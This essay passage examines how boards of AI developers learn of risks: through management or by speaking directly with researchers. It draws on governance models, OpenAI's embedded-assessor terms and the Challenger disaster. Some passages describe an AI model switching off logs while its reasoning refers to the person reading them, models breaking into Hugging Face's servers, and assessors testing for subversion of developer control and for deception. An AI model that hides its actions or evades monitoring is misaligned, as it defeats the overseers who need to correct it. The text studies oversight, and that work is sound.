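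If the channel is completely open and nobody checks whom a manager hires, a bad manager will always choose a bad worker, who has nothing credible to report about him. The company then gets no warnings and has weaker staff. Friebel and Raith proved that closing the channel entirely is more profitable in this case, as long as future output matters no more than present output and openness has no other benefits. In other cases, a fully or partly open channel may be best.

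A simpler example shows the same incentive, though it assumes that the manager earns a share of his team's output, whereas the managers in Friebel and Raith's model earn fixed wages. In the example, a strong hire produces 10 and a weak one 6. The manager receives a tenth of the output, plus 3 if he keeps his post. Skip-level access gives a strong hire a 50% chance of displacing him and a weak hire no chance.

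| | Manager's payoff from a strong hire | Manager's payoff from a weak hire |
|---|---|---|
| Without skip-level access | 1.0 + 3.0 = 4.0 | 0.6 + 3.0 = 3.6 |
| With skip-level access | 1.0 + 1.5 = 2.5 | 0.6 + 3.0 = 3.6 |

Access makes the manager switch from preferring the strong hire to preferring the weak one, and the company loses 4 units of output. Any risk above about 13% is enough to change his mind.

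It is hard to say how often this happens in real companies. Friebel and Raith collect remarks from management writers about bosses who resent subordinates going over their heads. They also cite a survey of 305 firms in which only 9% had staff appraise their own managers. This evidence suggests that managers dislike such arrangements and that companies avoid them, but it does not show that managers respond by hiring badly.

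### Overseers who listen but do not promote

The argument is weaker when the person at the top is a director asking about a dangerous AI model. In Friebel and Raith's model, the worker tells the principal that she is better than her manager, and the principal can give her his job. A director who asks a researcher about log tampering is not asking how she compares with her manager, and does not appoint team leads. If such conversations gave a strong hire only a 10% chance of displacing her manager, his payoff from hiring her would be 3.7, still slightly more than the 3.6 from a weak hire.

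Some risk remains, though. A director might tell the chief executive that the researcher seemed sharper than her boss. Friebel and Raith considered a rule barring employees from taking their immediate superior's job, and concluded that it would only partly protect managers. The principal might still dismiss a manager whom a subordinate had shown to be bad, and the subordinate might speak up hoping for a promotion elsewhere in the company.

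They expect companies to restrict skip-level contact most where subordinates are eligible for their superior's job. A chief executive's deputies might replace him, but a working-level researcher is very unlikely to. If this incentive operates at the top of a developer, a chief executive has more to fear from an impressive head of research than from a junior tester. Yet senior deputies are the people he would normally bring to a board meeting.

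Friebel and Raith's proof also leaves out any benefit of openness other than exposing bad managers. They include other benefits elsewhere in the model, and the larger these are, the more open the channel should be. Early warning of a dangerous AI model is one such benefit. A board that values it highly could accept somewhat weaker hiring in exchange, but this would make less sense if the weaker hires were the people who had to notice the danger.

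A company can also reduce the manager's fear directly by paying severance to managers who lose their posts even though their teams did well, as Friebel and Raith suggest. In the arithmetic above, a payment of a little more than 2.2 would make the manager prefer the strong hire again. The company would pay it half the time, at an average cost of about 1.1, to gain 4 units of output. Checking managers' hiring more closely would help too. So would a good job market, since managers who can easily find similar pay elsewhere have less to lose. Many team leads at frontier developers are probably in that position, unless leaving would mean giving up a lot of stock.

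### Why a chief executive might tell a strict board less

The second model concerns the chief executive. *A Theory of Friendly Boards* (Adams and Ferreira, 2005; published in the *Journal of Finance* in 2007) starts from the fact that boards both advise and monitor chief executives. Chief executives like advice because it improves their decisions and leaves them in charge, but they dislike monitoring because the board may overrule them. A board needs information to do either well, and in the model it depends on the chief executive for most of that information.

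Shareholders first choose how independent the board will be. The company then faces an unusual decision, such as whether to enter a new business, and the chief executive learns something important about it. Sometimes the board learns it too. Often only the chief executive knows, and he decides whether to tell the board. The board then gathers some information of its own and decides how hard to monitor. If the monitoring succeeds, the board imposes the project it prefers. Otherwise the chief executive chooses, with the board's advice.

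When a chief executive decides whether to share information with his board, he weighs better advice against a greater risk of losing control. Suppose the advice is worth 2 to him and losing control would mean a loss of 10. If sharing the information with a friendly board raises the chance that it will overrule him by 10 percentage points, his expected loss is 1, so he speaks. If sharing it with a strict board raises that chance by 30 points, his expected loss is 3, so he keeps quiet. Adams and Ferreira conclude that shareholders can sometimes do better with a friendlier board, since a very independent one may end up knowing less.

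Skip-level access could have a similar effect. A chief executive who expects every admission to lead to interviews with his staff may admit less. He may also tell his managers to put less in writing. Researchers would then know less about one another's work and have less to tell the directors.

But Adams and Ferreira assume much of what is in dispute. In their model, the chief executive can keep the board ignorant because it has few other sources of information, but directors who talk with researchers have more. They mention research on boards that learn from other insiders, but leave such sources out of their model. Direct access might lead the chief executive to tell the board less, but the board would still be better informed if researchers told it more than he held back. The model cannot show which effect is larger.

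The kind of board also matters. In Adams and Ferreira's model, the chief executive shares information because he wants advice on strategy. A safety committee mainly checks whether an AI model is safe enough to release, and he may not want its advice on that. Adams and Ferreira also found that the conflict disappears when one board advises and another monitors, as in some European countries. They suggest that a separate committee can partly achieve the same result. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee is only a partial example because its members also sit on the Foundation's board and so have both roles.

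Adams and Ferreira question whether a board can get information by punishing a chief executive who withholds it, because directors spend so little time in a company that they may not know what information they need. This is a fair point, and it arguably favors direct access to researchers. A director who has spent an afternoon with the testing team would at least know that logs exist and that models sometimes switch them off, and could then ask the chief executive better questions.

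His financial interests complicate the prediction further. *Strong Managers, Weak Boards?* (Adams and Ferreira, 2009) presents a later model in which a chief executive's ownership stake and his private benefits from the job have opposite effects on his willingness to share what he knows. Executives at AI developers may have a lot of both, so it is hard to guess how a particular one would respond to a stricter board.

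### When the chief executive's own conduct is in question

Going through management makes least sense when directors suspect the chief executive. If he has overridden a safeguard or misled the board about a test, asking him to arrange the interviews lets him choose whom the directors hear from. Friebel and Raith's model does not cover this case, because they assume that the principal wants what is best for the company and that only the manager below her abuses his position.

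*Earnings Manipulation and Incentives in Firms* (Friebel and Guriev, 2004) models companies whose top managers falsify earnings. Division heads can tell, so top managers have to pay them to keep quiet. A division head finds the fraud easier to prove when his own division is doing badly, so he can demand payment despite poor results and has less reason to work hard. A board that relied on division heads for information would not hear about the fraud, because they are part of the concealment. A safety team leader whose bonus depends on the chief executive could be in a similar position, even if nobody ever mentioned a bargain.

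Ordinary companies already make exceptions for such cases. American law requires the audit committees of listed companies to have a procedure for employees to complain confidentially and anonymously about accounting. Boards investigating an executive also hire outside lawyers, who interview staff without going through that executive. Someone who favors access through management can accept both exceptions and still want routine questions to go through the chief executive. But neither exception helps until somebody complains or a director becomes suspicious, and directors who get all their information from the chief executive may become suspicious very late.

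## The case for access on written terms

Complaint procedures and outside law firms are usually used after something has gone wrong. People who favor written terms want overseers and assessors to speak with staff in ordinary months too, under rules everyone has seen beforehand. In the example of the switched-off log, the chief executive would have agreed to such meetings a year earlier, so the committee's chair could meet the researcher without asking him that week. The chief executive would also know that the chair and the researcher could discuss test results but not, say, her team lead's performance.

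### What each party gains from rules

A developer that lets outsiders talk to its staff takes some risks. GovAI, a research institute, points out that assessors working on site will come across secrets unrelated to their work, sometimes by accident. They may also uncover improprieties that damage the company's reputation or expose it to legal trouble, and they take up the time of busy people. GovAI thinks a contract can deal with much of this. The company can vet the assessors, restrict what they carry out of the building and impose a cooling-off period after they leave. With these protections, a company might admit people it would otherwise turn away.

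Assessors want written terms because without them they depend on the company's goodwill. When the nonprofit Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it worked under a standard nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve what it published. METR (2026) disclosed this at the top of its report, but readers could not tell whether the approval process had changed anything. An agreement that gives the assessor the final say on wording removes most of that doubt.

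Terms agreed in advance also save time in an emergency. METR and another group, Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI in July and August 2026 investigating how its models had broken into Hugging Face's servers. According to GovAI, they could not query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data. There was also too much material for so few people, so they had to hand much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

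Under written terms, a director gets regular meetings without having to argue for each one with a chief executive who knows more about the subject than she does. Researchers also know in advance what they may say.

But the same rules can restrict contact as easily as protect it. A list of ten employees who may talk to an assessor also bars the assessor from talking to the rest. The case for written terms therefore depends heavily on what the terms are and who had the power to write them.

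### OpenAI's agreements with Delaware and California

In October 2025 the attorneys general of Delaware and California let OpenAI restructure in return for binding written commitments, including the mission-only rule for safety decisions and the Safety and Security Committee's power to halt a release. The agreements also give the nonprofit access to the company's employees and entitle the attorneys general to their own meetings.

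When OpenAI made the committee independent in 2024, it said that "company leadership" would brief the members on safety evaluations for major releases, and that they would receive regular reports on technical assessments of current and future models. A committee that relies on those briefings gets its information through management. If its members could also call on employees, they could check a briefing with the people who did the work.

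Access to researchers is harder for an executive to refuse when it is written into an agreement with a state. A director who asks to speak with a researcher as a favor can do little if the executive says the researcher is busy. But if the company promised that access to two attorneys general, she can point to the promise, and the attorneys general can ask about it at their own meetings.

However, part-time directors may rarely use the right. Not For Private Gain calls for OpenAI to disclose more in a forthcoming report, so that the public and the attorneys general can judge its progress. Without giving away secrets, such a report could include how many times the committee spoke with working-level researchers in the past year and whether managers were present.

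### The anonymous channel in California's SB 53

California law also covers cases where the employee speaks up first. The Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to provide an internal process for reporting dangers anonymously. The process must be open to employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, which would probably include the researcher in the example.

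She would need to believe in good faith that the company had broken the act's rules, or that its activities posed a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. Under the act, a single incident counts as a catastrophe only if it causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The company must then update her every month on its investigation and the actions it has taken in response. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except any whom the report accuses of wrongdoing.

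This gets a warning to directors even if every manager on the reporting line would cut it from a summary. But it would not work well for the switched-off log. The researcher has 25 suspicious cases and a disagreement about how to describe them, and she may doubt that this amounts to a specific and substantial danger. Even if she reports it, the directors might not hear about it for three months, and the launch is a week away.

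The act also refers to the developer's own officers and directors. This wording leaves out Anthropic's trustees, who do not sit on its board. If OpenAI Group counts as the developer, it may also leave out Zico Kolter and Paul Christiano, the two members of OpenAI's committee with the most expertise in AI, because they are only observers on the Group's board. Kolter might still learn of a report from the board papers he sees.

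OpenAI had an anonymous channel before the law required one. In April 2024 it opened an Integrity Line that employees can use at any hour, and its policy forbids retaliation against those who do. OpenAI says its compliance, legal, employee relations and security teams handle reports of possible violations. Much of its *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) is about misconduct, such as getting around accounting controls or breaking security rules. But nobody in the example misbehaved. The team lead wrote a true sentence that happened to leave out the worrying part, and a researcher might reasonably feel that an integrity line was the wrong place to complain about it.

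### The promises of September 2026

Embedded assessments don't require an employee to complain about anyone. Anthropic tried the first one in March 2026, when one METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems the company uses to monitor its own AI agents. The assessor found several vulnerabilities Anthropic had not known about, according to GovAI.

In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company was "unilaterally committing" to embedded assessors on an ongoing basis. He presented them as a way to verify that developers follow the safety practices they describe in public. Sam Altman followed on September 12 by promising independent evaluators "employee-like access" at OpenAI. His promise came after details of the Hugging Face attack had alarmed people in the field, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't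 be enough* (2026). Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft also signaled general support for the idea.

Altman's phrase is ambiguous, because employees at the same company can have very different access to information. An accountant at OpenAI presumably can't open the training records. GovAI suggests comparing the assessor's access with that of senior alignment researchers, or of employees who do similar risk assessments. By that standard, an assessor could read most of what the researcher in the example reads and talk to her whenever she was free.

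Ten days after Altman's promise, OpenAI published its own principles for such work. The company wants assessors to test its safety cases, structured arguments that it is managing an activity's risks adequately. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that developers would get time to fix problems before an assessor published them, and could ask for redactions. OpenAI also said that access should let assessors challenge its assumptions and identify risks it had missed.

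Giving a developer time to fix a problem before the finding is published makes good sense for a security hole, which criminals could use as soon as they read about it. The delay makes less sense when the finding is that a model deceives its testers, because there may be no patch for that, and the company could release the model while the public waited for the report.

### The four assessments at OpenAI

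OpenAI announced its first four embedded assessments on November 16, 2026. It said in the announcement, quoted by Mowshowitz, that the assessors would receive "some of the same internal resources our researchers use," including discussions with the researchers and engineers responsible for the work.

Apollo Research has the longest announced stay, with six people for four months. They will examine whether models try to subvert their developers' control, and whether anyone would notice such attempts. METR will look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for the results it achieves. Within that run, METR can set its own priorities and sample the relevant training records. OpenAI has also provisionally agreed to let METR assess its monitoring systems.

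Transluce will spend six weeks from early December reviewing the tests OpenAI uses to catch deception, manipulation and similar behavior in its models. Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training. OpenAI describes its own researchers as the main audience for Goodfire's findings, although Goodfire will publish some of the findings. Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work. The work may still make the models safer, but a director would have no particular reason to expect a warning from it.

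OpenAI must approve each person Transluce sends and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Transluce accepts no payment, but OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides devices and desks. Transluce can ask for more access during the six-week pilot, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. The final report will list what Transluce requested and what OpenAI declined.

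Conversations with staff have tighter limits. Apollo's team may speak with employees on an approved list without asking OpenAI first. If anyone else approaches the team, it must involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive, NPR reported. Transluce's published terms cover models, transcripts, tests and safety documents, but do not mention interviews.

Apollo also cannot publish what it learns from an employee on the employee's word alone. It must either establish the finding independently or obtain an attestation, which is OpenAI's formal confirmation that the information is right. If OpenAI declines, Apollo may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. A company can reasonably want this rule because employees sometimes misremember, and without it Apollo could publish a junior engineer's guess about another team's safeguards as a fact about OpenAI.

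OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but it may not ask for a redaction simply because a finding is unfavorable. These terms are better than METR's in June, when METR had to seek approval. Transluce keeps editorial control of its report too, but OpenAI can request the removal of intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce also cannot publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. This is a serious restriction, because some of the worst risks may arise before a model's release.

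When Transluce and OpenAI disagree about access or redactions, Transluce first goes to its contact at the company. It can then take the matter to OpenAI's executives and the Safety and Security Committee, or raise it with the committee directly if that does not settle it. The committee will also receive Transluce's complete, unredacted findings. This may be the most valuable term for an overseer, because the directors will be able to read material withheld from the public.

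### What could happen to one remark

Suppose the researcher from the invented example has lunch with one of Apollo's assessors and mentions the 25 cases in which the model's reasoning referred to the person who reads the log.

If she is on the approved list, she can tell him all this and answer his questions, but he then has to find a way to use it. Apollo's access includes selected models, monitoring systems and behaviors that the monitors have flagged, so he may be able to find the 25 cases himself. He would have known where to look from her remark, and Apollo could publish the finding without mentioning her.

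If the assessor can't access the records, he needs an attestation from OpenAI, and to get one he has to tell the company what he wants it to confirm. Perhaps four people know about the 25 cases, so the researcher's manager could probably guess which of them had lunch with him. OpenAI might confirm the remark promptly, or it might answer that the first test was faulty and the corrected figure is 12 in 1,000. A careful assessor would want to publish that correction alongside the original number.

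OpenAI could also decline to confirm the remark. Apollo could then report the refusal and explain how it limited its conclusions, but could not publish the remark unless it found other evidence. How much readers should infer from a refusal depends on how often OpenAI refuses. Suppose a remark is equally likely to be damaging or harmless, and the company refuses to confirm 90% of the damaging ones. If it refuses only 10% of the harmless ones, a reported refusal means a 90% chance that the remark was damaging. If cautious lawyers refuse 60% of the harmless ones, the chance is only 60%. A company that refused nearly everything could therefore hide a bad finding fairly well, even if every refusal was public. Readers could better judge refusals if assessors published how many attestations they requested and received.

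Even if OpenAI confirms a remark, it could ask Apollo to remove the supporting evidence, such as the model's written reasoning, because it is confidential. Readers would then have to take the conclusion on trust. Apollo could say that the redaction weakened the report.

If the researcher is not on the approved list, the assessor must involve OpenAI before they can discuss the log. OpenAI says assessors can ask to speak with people who aren't on the list, so it might agree. But the researcher would have to let the company know she wanted to talk before anyone had heard what she wanted to say, and many people would drop the subject instead.

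Transluce's assessors might find the 25 cases in old transcripts without speaking to the researcher. They could publish nothing about the model while it remained internal, but the finding could reach the Safety and Security Committee in the unredacted report. The directors could then use their access to employees to speak with the researcher, who could explain why she thought the 25 cases mattered more than the other 15.

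Publication rules therefore matter less to an overseer than to the public. Apollo describes the attestation rule as a limit on what it may publish. An assessor who could not publish an employee's remark might still be able to repeat it to a director, unless another term forbade that. An agreement written for a board's benefit should state whether the assessor may do so, because a nervous assessor will otherwise probably say nothing.

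### Criticism of OpenAI's terms

The critics mostly accept that written terms are necessary, but they object that these terms give much less than Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that "the assessors have very narrow scopes to their access." She said that only two of the four seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. She considers these conversations important because employees can tell an assessor what he is missing.

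Von Arx also complained that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack. She has a point, since people often write in a chat what they would leave out of a report, and assessors could read those messages without anyone having to come forward. But Slack also contains much private and commercial material unrelated to safety, and employees who knew that outsiders were reading might move their franker conversations elsewhere. Access to the channels where safety teams discuss tests and alarms would be a reasonable compromise, though it too might make people more guarded.

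Mowshowitz welcomed the assessments and thought OpenAI had chosen good partners, but the announcement made him uneasy. OpenAI presented the program as fulfilling commitments under a White House accord and didn't mention the September promise. He took this as a sign that the company was retreating from that promise, but hoped he was wrong.

Two of the assessors have also described their own terms as limited. Transluce wrote that its access is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access. Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, said OpenAI had treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training," according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). Researchers at Nightingale warned that Apollo might be unable to reach a definitive result. Apollo can make such statements because it insisted on the right to explain the conditions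 and limits of its work publicly. METR made a similar disclosure in June, but this time the agreement includes the right to do so.

OpenAI replied that embedded evaluations have no standards yet. Its spokesperson, Gaby Raila, told NPR that the company expects to "deepen these relationships over time" and to share what it learns. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work with outside assessors, said the assessors were getting deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models the company's researchers use.

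The industry has not settled on a standard, and there are good reasons to keep a first attempt small. If an assessor leaked a model's weights in the first month, other developers would probably refuse to give assessors access. But OpenAI could have built on existing work. The AI Evaluator Forum had published its minimum conditions two months earlier, and GovAI had made detailed recommendations. The table compares GovAI's recommendations with what Apollo and Transluce have announced.

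| Subject | What GovAI recommends | What the assessors at OpenAI get |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Similar to that of employees doing the same kind of work, with reasons given for any refusal | Selected models and records; OpenAI decides on Transluce's further requests |
| Length | Continuous | Four months for Apollo, six weeks for Transluce |
| Public reports | Detailed, at least every quarter | Two from Apollo, one from Transluce |
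| Redaction | A narrow right to remove sensitive information | Confidential information for Apollo; any non-public information for Transluce |
| Unresolved concerns | To the board or another oversight body, and to government if that fails | Transluce can go to the Safety and Security Committee |

OpenAI comes closest to the recommendations in its handling of unresolved concerns, because Transluce can reach directors without going through an executive. It falls furthest short on access and length of stay. A longer stay would make conversations with staff more useful, since people tend to speak more freely to someone they have worked beside for a year. Anthropic has promised an ongoing arrangement, which is better in this respect, provided the assessors can also talk to a wide range of employees.

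GovAI also says the developer should publish which recommendations it will adopt and then report on its progress. Otherwise, a company could let excellent assessors speak with everyone and still change nothing.

Transluce and OpenAI plan to follow the six-week pilot with a more complete assessment in early 2027, with broader and deeper access, but they have not finalized the details. OpenAI's reply will look more convincing if the final terms let assessors interview staff and publish results about internal models. But Transluce is in a weak position to insist on those terms, because OpenAI does not have to invite it back and an assessor that asks for too much may lose the access it has.

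The Safety and Security Committee is in a stronger position to ask for more, and it will soon have Transluce's full account of what the first set of terms allowed. The committee could, for example, put every safety researcher on the approved list and let assessors bring employees' remarks to it without an attestation. Executives could still protect real secrets, but they would have to argue for specific exclusions to the people who are supposed to be checking them.

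## Is bad news lost on its way to the top?

Overseers would not need rights of access or written terms, which take time and can cause friction, if bad news reliably reached them through managers. But at each step up a reporting line, someone has to choose to pass on unwelcome news, and psychologists have studied that choice for more than fifty years.

### Experiments on withholding bad news

The reluctance to pass on bad news is known as the MUM effect, because people keep mum about undesirable messages. Sidney Rosen and Abraham Tesser ran one of the first tests in 1970, with 36 subjects. While each subject worked on a task, an experimenter came in and said that another participant should call home about either good or bad news. That participant, who was secretly working with the experimenters, then arrived. Nearly every subject mentioned the message. But even when asked whether they knew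 anything more, only 26% of those who had heard that the news was bad said so, compared with 82% of those who had heard that it was good, according to *Media Selection for the Delivery of Good and Bad News* (Head, Griffin and Bateman, 1984).

That is a large gap, though the sample was small. Rosen and Tesser also tried to rule out ordinary motives for silence, such as an obvious punishment for the messenger, according to The Decision Lab's *The MUM Effect*. A researcher whose team lead decides her next project has more to lose than their subjects did, so she might be more reluctant to pass on bad news. But reporting test results is her job, which might make her less reluctant.

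In a 1972 follow-up, when the person affected by the news came into the room, every subject passed on good news but only half passed on bad news. When a bystander came in instead, 85% told the bystander what kind of news it was. If the same holds in companies, a researcher may find it easier to tell a director about a dangerous test result than to tell the executive whose launch it would delay.

But people can be reluctant to give bad news and still give it. Dibble (2017), in *It's More Than Self-Presentation*, asked students to imagine glimpsing a close friend's exam score and then being asked about it by the friend. Among the 309 students in the analysis, reluctance averaged 5.44 on a seven-point scale when the friend had failed and 2.27 when the friend had passed. Whether the news was good or bad explained about 53% of the variation in reluctance, but only 11% of the variation in how likely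 the students said they were to tell the friend. Their main worry was upsetting the friend, and fear of blame mattered much less. A rule against retaliation would do little to reduce reluctance that comes from not wanting to upset someone.

The effect is also less consistent outside the laboratory. For *Reluctance to transmit bad news when the recipient is unknown* (1979), researchers left postcards on public transport in five European cities as if they had been lost. People returned more cards with good news than with bad news, but only when the message was important, and not in Madrid. Instructions can matter too. Head and colleagues had 35 students play middle managers who had to tell junior managers whether their budget requests had succeeded. The students most often chose to deliver the bad news face to face.

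Most of this research concerns friends, strangers or people lower in a hierarchy. In the early 1960s, William Read studied upward reports by comparing managers' views of their own problems with their bosses' views of them. The more a manager wanted promotion, the less accurate the boss's picture tended to be, especially where the manager did not trust the boss. This fits with filtering, although a correlation cannot show that the managers held anything back on purpose.

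### The night before the Challenger launch

On January 28, 1986, the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff, killing all seven people aboard. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident found that seals in a joint of the right-hand solid rocket booster had failed and hot gas had burned through. The seals were rubber O-rings, which had to spring outward within a fraction of a second as the joint opened under pressure, but cold rubber is stiff and springs outward slowly.

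Morton Thiokol, a contractor in Utah, built the boosters. A warning from one of its engineers would normally go through Thiokol's managers to Lawrence Mulloy, who ran the booster project at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center. It would then go to his boss, Stanley Reinartz, then to Arnold Aldrich, who managed the whole shuttle program, and finally to Jesse Moore at NASA headquarters.

After a booster seal failed in 1985, Lawrence Mulloy, who managed NASA's shuttle booster project, imposed a formal constraint on further launches, then waived it for six flights in a row. The commission that investigated the Challenger disaster found that neither Arnold Aldrich nor Jesse Moore, both above Mulloy in the shuttle program, knew about the constraint or the waivers.

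On the afternoon of January 27, Thiokol's engineers learned that the temperature at launch would be about 26°F. The coldest O-rings on any earlier flight had been at 53°F, and more soot had got past the first seal on that flight than on any other. On a first conference call, Judson Lovingood, Reinartz's deputy, thought Thiokol was recommending a delay, and he urged Reinartz to alert Aldrich. Reinartz, on the same call, heard only questions that needed looking into, and he decided not to tell Aldrich.

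A longer conference began at 8:45 that evening. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer who worked on the seals, described how grease between the O-rings had turned as black as coal. Somebody pointed out that another flight had leaked at 75°F. When asked to quantify his concern, Boisjoly said he couldn't. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president of engineering, then recommended not launching below 53°F. George Hardy of Marshall said he was appalled by the recommendation but would not launch against the contractor's advice. Mulloy objected that Thiokol was proposing a new launch rule on the eve of a flight, and that NASA might have to wait until April to meet it.

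Thiokol's staff asked for five minutes to talk privately and took thirty. One engineer, Arnold Thompson, sketched the joint for the managers, and Boisjoly showed them photographs of the soot. Both stopped when they saw they were not persuading the managers. The senior manager present, Jerald Mason, told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers then decided among themselves. Lund later testified that Thiokol normally had to show that a flight was safe, but that evening it had tried to prove the motor would fail and could not.

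At about 11 p.m. Thiokol told NASA it now recommended launching. Reinartz asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke up. Some of Kennedy's advisers had similarly kept their doubts to themselves before the Bay of Pigs invasion.

Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, kept arguing in person with Mulloy and Reinartz. Soon afterwards the two men phoned Aldrich about rough seas, which might prevent ships from recovering the boosters' parachutes. They apparently did not mention the O-rings. McDonald, who was delivering Thiokol's written recommendation to a nearby office, overheard part of the call.

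At 5 a.m. Mulloy told William Lucas, the director of Marshall, that Thiokol had raised a concern about the cold and resolved it. Lucas was outside the chain for launch decisions and told nobody above him. Moore, Aldrich, the launch director and the director of the Kennedy Space Center all testified that they had not known of Thiokol's objections. The launch director said he would not have launched if he had known. People might say this after a disaster whether or not it was true, but the commission also thought it highly unlikely that the decision-makers would have launched if they had known all the facts.

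Mulloy did not think he had hidden anything. He testified that no launch rule had been broken, that his level of management had resolved the issue, and that it handled many problems without telling Aldrich or Moore. Managers have to settle some problems without reporting them, since nobody can run a shuttle program while hearing about every fault. But this practice let the people who had argued for launching decide whether their superiors needed to know about the dispute.

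This is strong evidence for skip-level access. Aldrich would probably have learned what he needed to know from a two-minute call to McDonald or Boisjoly. He had no reason to call unless he regularly made such calls, and the engineers were unlikely to call him. Boisjoly testified that he'd had his say and respected management's right to decide.

### Feynman questions the engineers

The physicist Richard Feynman, who sat on the commission that investigated the Challenger accident, was eager to talk to technical people himself. Feynman (1987) recalls asking engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory to brief him before the commission first met. In the second line of his notes from the briefing, he wrote that O-ring seals had been scorched. Senior officials later said they had known nothing about a problem with the seals.

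He learned less through official channels. He asked NASA how quickly the rubber springs back in the cold, and his request passed down through several layers of staff. The answer was about rubber that had been squeezed for two hours, but he had wanted to know what happens within fractions of a second. At a public hearing, he then put a piece of O-ring from a model in a glass of ice water, and it failed to spring back.

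At Marshall, Feynman asked to meet a few of the engineers who worked on the shuttle's main engines, without managers. Managers came anyway, with a thick book of slides. After two hours, he asked everyone to write down the probability that an engine failure would ruin a flight. Three engineers wrote about 1 in 200. The fourth person, Lovingood, who had wanted Aldrich alerted on the eve of the launch, said 1 in 100,000 when pressed for a number.

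Feynman found a similar gap in estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle. *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, his appendix to the commission's report, put the working engineers' figure at roughly 1 in 100 and management's at 1 in 100,000. At management's figure, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one. In a passage quoted by Laboratorium (2003), Feynman gave one possible explanation: managers sincerely believed their figure, which would show "an almost incredible lack of communication" with their engineers.

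But the engineers did not all agree. Engineers at Rocketdyne, which made the main engines, estimated the engines' chance of failure at 1 in 10,000, while an independent consultant thought it was 1 or 2 in 100. An overseer who had spoken only with Rocketdyne's engineers would have been far too confident.

By asking engineers, Feynman got an estimate of 1 in 100, which was a thousand times higher than management's but still about ten times too low. *Shuttle Risk Progression*, a later study by NASA analysts, used thirty years of flights to recalculate the early risks. It put the chance of catastrophe at about 1 in 9 on each of the first nine missions and 1 in 10 on each of the next sixteen, ending with the Challenger disaster, collectSPACE reported.

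The first 24 flights all returned safely, which misled NASA about the risk. If the chance of losing a flight was 1 in 100, a run like that would happen 79% of the time, so it could not show whether the engineers or the managers were right. At the recalculated odds, it would happen only about 7% of the time, so if those odds are correct, NASA had been very lucky.

Feynman also found that news got lost even where nobody seems to have been hiding it. The man in charge of assembling the boosters at Kennedy complained that his workers had ignored the manual while forcing a rocket back into shape. The foreman had never heard of the complaint, and the workers had in fact followed the manual. They had noticed many other problems and had ideas for fixing them, but they had to report in writing, and many were not good at writing memos. An overseer could learn a lot by talking to such people.

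When Feynman examined the shuttle's flight software, he found that the engineers and managers working on it understood each other well and kept to their standards. An overseer might therefore find a serious gap in one team and none in another, which is a reason to speak with several. To explain the poor communication elsewhere at NASA, Feynman guessed that its leaders had exaggerated the shuttle's abilities to win money from Congress, and then preferred not to hear about its difficulties. He admitted that many people had told him this theory was wrong.

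### What the engineers had come to accept

The sociologist Diane Vaughan began studying the Challenger disaster believing that managers had knowingly broken the rules. In the archives she "found something completely different," she says in Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*. NASA had mostly followed its own procedures, and for years engineers as well as managers had judged it safe to fly with damaged O-rings.

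She called this the normalization of deviance. The designers had not expected hot gas to damage the seals at all. When it did, engineers studied the damage, made a repair and concluded that the remaining risk was acceptable. The next flight returned safely. In *System Effects*, Vaughan explains why the warnings seemed less alarming at the time than they do now. After a flight with damage, the next might have little or none, which suggested that the repair had worked. Some incidents arose in such unusual conditions that nobody expected a repeat. Eventually damage became so common that it seemed a normal part of flying.

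Vaughan rejects the idea that individuals kept the history of the O-rings from their superiors. Aldrich's search of the files helps to reconcile her view with his and Moore's testimony. He found that O-ring damage had come up in the reviews before earlier flights, at first with limited concern and later as another instance that was "not of concern." Because the booster project did not classify the damage as an anomaly, the damage never appeared in the reports meant to track anomalies. His office had received the fact along with a judgment that it did not matter. The summary in the invented example, "Log tampering fell to about 1 per cent," misleads in much the same way.

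Even Boisjoly had accepted some of the risk. One of the charts he used to argue against launching also set out why Thiokol had kept flying. He testified that tests of the seals had given him a "comfort basis" for continuing to fly under normal conditions, but he objected to this launch because the cold took the shuttle outside them. Other engineers had been alarmed for months, though, and according to Feynman some wrote letters with phrases like "HELP!" and "RED ALERT." Vaughan's account is therefore better at explaining why NASA kept flying for years than why it launched that morning.

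So what an overseer would have learned from Thiokol's engineers depended on when she asked. On January 27 they would have told her not to launch. In the second half of 1985 several would have told her that the joint badly needed work. A year or two earlier, they might have told her in good faith that they understood the damage and could live with it. By speaking directly with people lower down, an overseer can learn what they know, but she can't learn about a danger that none of them still recognizes.

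NASA's later history shows how hard this is to fix. After Challenger, it let engineers take part in every stage of its flight readiness reviews, not just the lower ones, and brought astronauts into management. In 2003 the shuttle Columbia was lost because insulating foam had struck its wing during launch. Foam had been coming off for years, and NASA had come to accept that too. Vaughan, who worked on the investigation, also blames budget cuts, schedule pressure and a weak safety office, so the accident does not prove that the wider access was useless. But including more engineers could not help much while the engineers themselves thought foam was harmless. NASA's outside safety panel did not help much either, because it visited infrequently and heard only about problems that engineers had already defined as serious. A part-time director could easily be in the same position.

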